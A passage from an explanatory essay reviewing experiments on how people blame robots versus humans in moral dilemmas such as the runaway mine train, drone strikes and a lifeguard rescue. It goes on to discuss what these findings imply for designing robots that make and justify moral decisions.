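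In the talk, Malle listed *Different morals for moral robots?*, a paper on the mine studies, as in preparation. The same seven researchers published *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* in *Cognition* in 2025. Bonnefon's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* describes the 2025 paper as a deep exploration of when people judge humans and machines differently for the same decision. Together with a paper on euthanasia decisions, it reports more than 20 studies. Bonnefon thinks this shows how thorough researchers will have to be to reach a satisfying theory of how people judge machines.

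### How much of a mind people see

The simplest version of the mind explanation, that people blame robots less because robots have less of a mind, fits only some of the evidence. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a 2024 study, found that people blame an AI more when they perceive more of a mind in it. The explanation also fits the participants who refuse to blame a robot because it is just a machine. But it cannot explain the results of the mine dilemma. A lack of mind should lower the blame for both action and inaction, yet participants who accept the robot as a moral agent blame it more than the human for inaction.

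A more promising version is that people attend to different things when they judge different kinds of mind. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested this in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), using British participants recruited online, 625 of whom gave valid answers. Each participant read about an agent called Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The machines were described as having different levels of *agency*, the ability to plan and act, and *experience*, the ability to feel. One machine was high in both, one was low in both, one was high only in agency, and one was high only in experience.

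Participants then read nine short scenarios. In one, Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. In another, Alice sets salaries at a company and consistently gives women smaller raises. For each scenario, participants rated how wrong Alice's action was, how harmful and how intentional. The researchers then estimated how much harm and intention contributed to the judgment of wrongness, with this formula:

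wrongness = constant + a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention

The last term allows harm to matter more when an action is intentional. The estimates for the human and for the four machines combined were:

| Agent | Constant | Harm (a) | Intention (b) | Harm × intention (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Machines | 0.199 | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 |

The formula shows that people judge machines more by the harm done and humans more by what they meant to do. If an accident scores 0.8 for harm and 0.2 for intention, on scales from 0 to 1, its wrongness is 0.53 for a machine and 0.43 for a human. If the scores are reversed, so that the action is deliberate but does little harm, the machine's wrongness falls to 0.46 and the human's rises to 0.54.

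When participants perceived more agency in a machine, their judgments of it became more like judgments of humans. Perceiving more experience, meaning the capacity to feel, made no such difference. This counts against the empathy explanation, though not decisively. People should find it easier to imagine the position of a machine that can feel, but they could believe that a machine feels fear without imagining how it would feel to stand at the switch. The study also measured wrongness rather than blame, and most of its scenarios were accidents or misconduct, not dilemmas.

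If people focus more on harm when they judge a robot, then in the mine dilemma they should blame the robot more than the human for inaction, which lets four people die, and less for action, which kills one. Both effects appeared in the American studies of 2015 and 2016. However, the second effect largely disappears when researchers exclude people who refuse to judge a robot, and a focus on harm does not explain why only the first would remain.

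Other research suggests that feeling does matter. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave robots and humans backstories about either emotions or thinking, then described something they had done wrong. People credited the robots with more moral knowledge when the backstory was emotional. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because moral knowledge is a different measure from the weight people give to intentions. A robot's apparent feelings could persuade people that it knows right from wrong without changing how they judge what it does.

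A robot's appearance could also change how much of a mind people see in it. In research that Malle presented in the same talk, 510 people each rated the mental capacities of one of 24 real robots. The more human a robot looked, the more capacities people attributed to it, with correlations between .49 and .60. If perceived mind determined blame, people's judgments of humanlike robots should be reliably closer to their judgments of humans. The results of the experiments with drawings and photographs, described above, were not that consistent, which suggests that perceived mind is at most one influence among several.

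The wording of a story may matter more than the robot's looks. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments on how people judge a robot or a human whose action turns out well or badly. When the story described the agent in mental terms, people held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, as they did the human. But they judged only the human to have acted more intentionally when the consequences were bad.

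The researchers then removed the mental language and clarified the question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. For both agents, people now saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, and were more willing to praise than to blame. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people assume the best about an agent when a story does not mention a guilty state of mind. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the clearer question may account for part of the reversal.

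This matters for the mine dilemma because participants read that the robot "recognizes" what will happen, "needs to decide" and "decides". Using the same mental language for the human and the robot keeps the two versions identical, as a fair comparison requires, but it also presents the robot as having the abilities that would make it blameworthy. If participants read only that the robot's control system left the switch unchanged, far fewer might blame it. The experiments show how people judge a robot once they have read that it understands and decides. Malle acknowledged in the talk that people morally evaluate robots "if described as having mental capacities".

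### When the agent plainly breaks a norm

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) concluded that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they perceive them as autonomous. In two studies of interactions between humans and autonomous machines, people blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed it, regardless of which was the machine. In a third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was human.

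That conclusion agrees with the similar norm judgments in the drone studies and most of the mine studies, and it is evidence against the idea that people simply blame machines less. It need not conflict with the human-robot asymmetry. If one agent has followed a norm and another has broken it, people can assign blame mostly on that basis. In the mine dilemma, either decision leads to a death that the other would have prevented, so a good excuse can matter more. The asymmetry may come from whose excuses people accept.

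A clear norm does not always lead people to blame humans and machines equally, though. More than 80% of the people in the drone studies agreed that the agent should launch the missile, so cancelling was a fairly clear violation, but people still blamed the pilot more than the machines for it. The pilot had commanders to defy, and when the story no longer included that defiance, much of the reason for treating the pilot differently was gone.

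## What the findings mean for designing robots

Malle and Scheutz ran these experiments partly to help people who build robots. In several papers from around 2015, they argued that autonomous robots will sooner or later face choices in which somebody gets hurt whatever the robot does. Scheutz and Malle give the example of a self-driving car, which can kill even though it has no weapons. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. The car can't brake in time, parked cars block the way to the right, and swerving left could cause a worse crash with oncoming traffic. Scheutz argued that the programs robots used to choose their actions ignored the moral side of such choices, and so were unfit to make them.

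People expect certain choices from a robot and blame it when it makes others. For people to trust it, the robot must either meet their expectations or explain why it did not. It therefore needs a way to make moral decisions and a way to justify them. The 2015 blame ratings suggest that it will need justifications most when it fails to act, because that is when people blamed the robot more than the repairman.

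### How far public opinion can guide a designer

Few people would dispute that robots will face such choices, but the claim that people expect different things of robots and humans is weaker than it looked in 2015. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report that Malle and colleagues have since found, across thirteen studies, that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas. People still blame humans and robots differently for inaction, but the difference varies with the wording of the story and perhaps with the robot's appearance.

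The mine experiments did not test whether a good explanation from a robot would restore people's trust, though the claim is plausible. They measured blame, and the robot never gave its reasons.

Scheutz and Malle hoped that their results would inform the functional, moral and legal requirements for robots, so that people would find the robots' actions as acceptable as possible. But people can expect or accept an action that is wrong, and a survey cannot show that the action is right. The results still support a more modest argument, that a company whose robot will do something most people object to should know this in advance and be ready to defend the robot's action.

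Whether a robot has a humanoid or a mechanical body may affect how much people blame it. But the later experiments had conflicting results about which body draws more blame, so a company choosing between them would have to test its own design on the people who will work with the robot.

A robot that follows orders should make clear who gave them. In the drone studies, people seemed to excuse a pilot who followed the commanders' recommendation but not a machine that did the same. But naming the commanders may not be enough, since participants had already read that the commanders approved the strike. People would probably also need to know that those commanders have authority over the machine, and who takes responsibility for what it does.

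Designers should also allow for differences in norms between countries, but the Japanese and American results give them little reason to program the robot differently for each. Participants in the two countries differed mostly in their judgments of the human, while roughly half in each country said that the robot could open the chute. Whichever choice designers program, it would go against the views of nearly half the public.

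### A robot that can justify what it did

In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) proposed what they describe as a first attempt at a system to help a robot avoid blame and respond to any blame it can't avoid. The system controls how the robot carries out its actions, checking ahead for norm violations and trying to prevent them. If every available action would violate some norm, it gets guidance from a component called the "ethical reasoner". It also records what the robot did and which results might have violated a norm, so that the robot can justify its actions later.

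Scheutz and colleagues say that the system can detect only some violations. Detecting them is hard partly because norms depend on context, as Malle and Scheutz explain in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015). People work out which norms apply from the place, the time of day, and the roles and relationships of those present. For example, moving a rail switch is routine maintenance on most days, but it kills a miner if one is standing on the side rail.

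For example, the repair robot in the mine might have two norms: do not cause a person's death, and save people from death when you can.

1. The robot predicts that the train will kill the four miners if it leaves the switch alone. That would violate the norm about saving people.
2. It considers switching the train and predicts that this will kill the single miner, which would violate the norm about causing death.
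3. It looks for an action that violates neither norm, such as shouting a warning, but the miner is wearing a headset and there is no time to reach him.
4. It asks the ethical reasoner. The designers have ranked the norm against causing death above the norm about saving people, so the answer is to leave the switch alone.
5. The four miners die. The robot's record now contains its predictions, the actions it rejected, the ranking it used and the norm it violated.

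Someone will ask why the robot did nothing. It could answer that it foresaw the four deaths but could have prevented them only by killing a man who was in no danger, which its rules forbid even when more people would live. This would be better than answering that the switch stayed in its original position, which is true but doesn't justify the robot's inaction.

Many listeners would reject that answer, since most participants in these studies thought the robot was permitted to switch the train. But they would at least know which rule they objected to, and the mine's owners could change it. Malle and Scheutz think of blame as a kind of teaching, because it gives people reasons not to violate a norm again. Blame can only work this way on a robot that can take the criticism into account the next time it chooses.

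The repairman can say that he could not bring himself to kill someone, but the robot does not have that excuse. A robot that talked about its anguish, as a designer might want after Malle's experiment with a robot that "struggles", would be lying unless it felt any. It could honestly say that the ethical reasoner rated the two options almost equally bad, or that time was running out, if its record showed this. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a robot may have to show people that it cares about certain outcomes before they will trust it. A designer would have to do this without inventing feelings for the robot.

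### Robots that give advice

A robot could also leave the decision to a person and only give advice. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, adapted the mine dilemma to study how people judge such advice. A repairman and an assistant, who is either a human or a robot, notice the runaway train together. The repairman quickly asks for the assistant's opinion, and the assistant suggests either switching the train or leaving it alone.

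The researchers wanted to know whether a robot should recommend what people expect of a robot or what they expect of the human it advises. Earlier results suggested that the two expectations might differ.

The researchers recruited 555 people and assigned twice as many to read about the robot as about the human, because they expected to exclude many of those who read about the robot. They excluded the 38.9% of this group who rejected the robot as a target of blame. After this and other exclusions, each group had 71 to 77 people.

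On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave the human assistant 3.3 points of blame for suggesting the switch and 3.4 for suggesting inaction. They gave the robot 4.2 and 5.3. The evidence that people blamed the robot more than the human was very strong for advice not to act, but inconclusive for advice to act. Participants also rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 7, averaging 4.7 after advice to switch and 3.9 after advice not to.

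Starr and colleagues conclude that people prefer a robot to recommend what they would expect the robot to do. A simpler explanation is that most people think switching is the better choice and trust whoever recommends it. Participants also trusted the human assistant more for recommending the switch. The robot received about one point less blame for recommending action than inaction, but the researchers' test of that difference was inconclusive.

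A company that wanted people to trust its robot might program it to recommend switching the train. That advice could bring more blame on the person who follows it, since participants in 2015 blamed the repairman more for switching than for not switching. Starr and colleagues asked for judgments before the repairman decided, so their results do not show how people would divide the blame afterwards.

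They also warn against choosing advice only because people like it. They cite research suggesting that people may like some of a robot's rebukes for immoral behaviour partly because the rebukes reinforce gender stereotypes.

### When people are reminded of the engineers

Most of these experiments describe the robot without mentioning its designers. Chen and Xie, at the University of Hong Kong, tested whether mentioning them changes people's judgments. In August 2025 they gave the mine dilemma to 1,002 American adults, using quotas to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. One group judged the repairman and another judged the robot. A third group judged the same robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last group judged the engineers themselves, and said whether the engineers may program the robot to divert the train and whether they should.

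| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Diverting should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot alike. The 5.6-point difference in what people said each should do could easily be due to chance (p = .143). Support for diverting the train fell when the story mentioned the engineers, and the four groups differed significantly on both what was permissible (p = .034) and what should happen (p = .006).

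The comparisons between pairs of groups are less uniform. Fewer people said that diverting was permissible (p = .029) or should happen (p = .008) when they read about the programmed robot than when they read about the robot alone. Comparing the engineers with the robot alone gave p-values of .053 and .001. Fewer people called diverting permissible for the programmed robot and the engineers than for the repairman (p = .027 and .050), but the differences in what should happen were not significant (p = .233 and .058).

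This is moderately strong evidence. Chen and Xie registered these analyses before collecting the data, so they could not choose comparisons based on the results. But they made ten comparisons between pairs of groups, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below .005. Only one result meets this standard, the 13.4-point difference between judgments of what the robot should do and what the engineers should program it to do. That result is worth replicating, preferably outside the United States as well.

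Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but object to making it a standing rule, as engineers do when they program a robot. Or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. In their typed reasons, 12.4% of participants who judged the programmed robot objected to a robot making life-and-death decisions, which fits the second explanation. Only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers gave that reason, although they were the least willing to say that the train should be diverted. The first explanation may therefore fit their answers better. These figures are tentative because a language model sorted the answers and the analysis was exploratory.

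Given these results, a designer who wants to follow public opinion has to choose whether the robot should do what people think a human should do, what they think a robot should do, or what they think engineers should program it to do. Chen and Xie call this the alignment target problem and do not claim to solve it. They point out that people might approve of a robot's behaviour until they learn that somebody programmed it deliberately.

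Companies have good reason to pay attention to how people judge the engineers. After a fatal accident, investigators and journalists will ask who designed the robot, and the public will then judge it knowing something about its history. In this dilemma, however, a majority favoured diverting the train no matter whom Chen and Xie asked people to judge. That choice would matter more where opinion is more evenly divided.

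The wording of the question also matters. Of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said it should happen. A company that asked only what its robot is permitted to do would misread those 89 people.

### Why "build utilitarian robots" is too simple

Most people say that the robot should divert the train. The lifeguard dilemma mentioned earlier, in which a rescuer can save either two drunk boaters or the fisherman they crashed into, is a good test of whether designers should turn that into a rule that robots always save as many people as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of the dilemma: seven experiments with 3,752 people in total, and an online survey of about 19,000 people. Because the lifeguard has to save someone, these studies avoid a problem with the mine dilemma, where people who dislike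 the robot's inaction may simply dislike a robot that stands idle.

In the online survey, 72.5% of respondents gave the highest possible rating to a robot that saved the innocent fisherman, compared with 12.8% for a robot that saved the two drunk people. When an engine fault had caused the accident, people found saving the two people only very slightly more acceptable than saving the fisherman.

Unlike the survey, the experiments included a human lifeguard for comparison. In one with 912 people, Sundvall and colleagues varied whether the fisherman or the pair had been drunk. Participants were harshest towards a robot that saved a drunk fisherman and left two innocent people to drown, rating its decision 0.69 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale than the same decision by a human. In another experiment, with 915 people, the fisherman and the pair were equally innocent or equally at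 fault. This time participants preferred the lifeguard to save two people instead of one, and they again judged the robot more harshly than the human for saving only one.

Across the experiments, people judged robots and humans about equally when they saved the innocent, but judged robots somewhat more harshly than humans (by 0.29 standard deviations) when they saved the guilty. This suggests that people want a robot to follow whichever norm matters most in the situation, and forgive it less than a human when it does not. Saving more lives is one such norm, but here innocence mattered more. Sundvall and colleagues caution that the number of lives might matter more if the choice were between five people and one.

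The result also illustrates why public opinion should not have the last word. To satisfy these participants, a rescue robot would have to decide within seconds who had caused an accident, then let people drown based on that judgment. A designer could reasonably refuse to build such a robot, even if it were popular.

Many people would rather machines did not make such decisions at all. In the nine studies of *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked who should make decisions in driving, criminal justice, medicine and war. On a five-point scale, people rated the acceptability of a human driver making life-and-death decisions at 4.33, and of a computer program making them at 2.80. The preference for humans held even when the outcome was good. When a risky operation saved a child from paralysis, people still found it less acceptable for a computer to have decided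 to operate than for a doctor (2.71 against 3.43).

Bigman and Gray's finding can be reconciled with Chen and Xie's finding that people judge the robot and the repairman alike, because the studies asked different questions. Bigman and Gray asked whether the machine should have the decision in the first place. Participants in the mine studies read about a robot already standing at the switch, and said what it may or should do there. Someone can think that robots should not make such choices and also think that this robot, now that it has to make one, should save the four miners.

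More people accepted the computer as an adviser than as the decision-maker. Out of 100 people, 4 wanted the computer to decide about the child's operation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice. However, participants' judgments of the robot adviser in the mine suggest that limiting a machine to advice doesn't avoid blame. It also requires a person with enough time to listen.

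A higher success rate made people favor the computer only when they were choosing between it and a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when other participants rated either the doctor or the computer alone, the higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings, even though they had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average.
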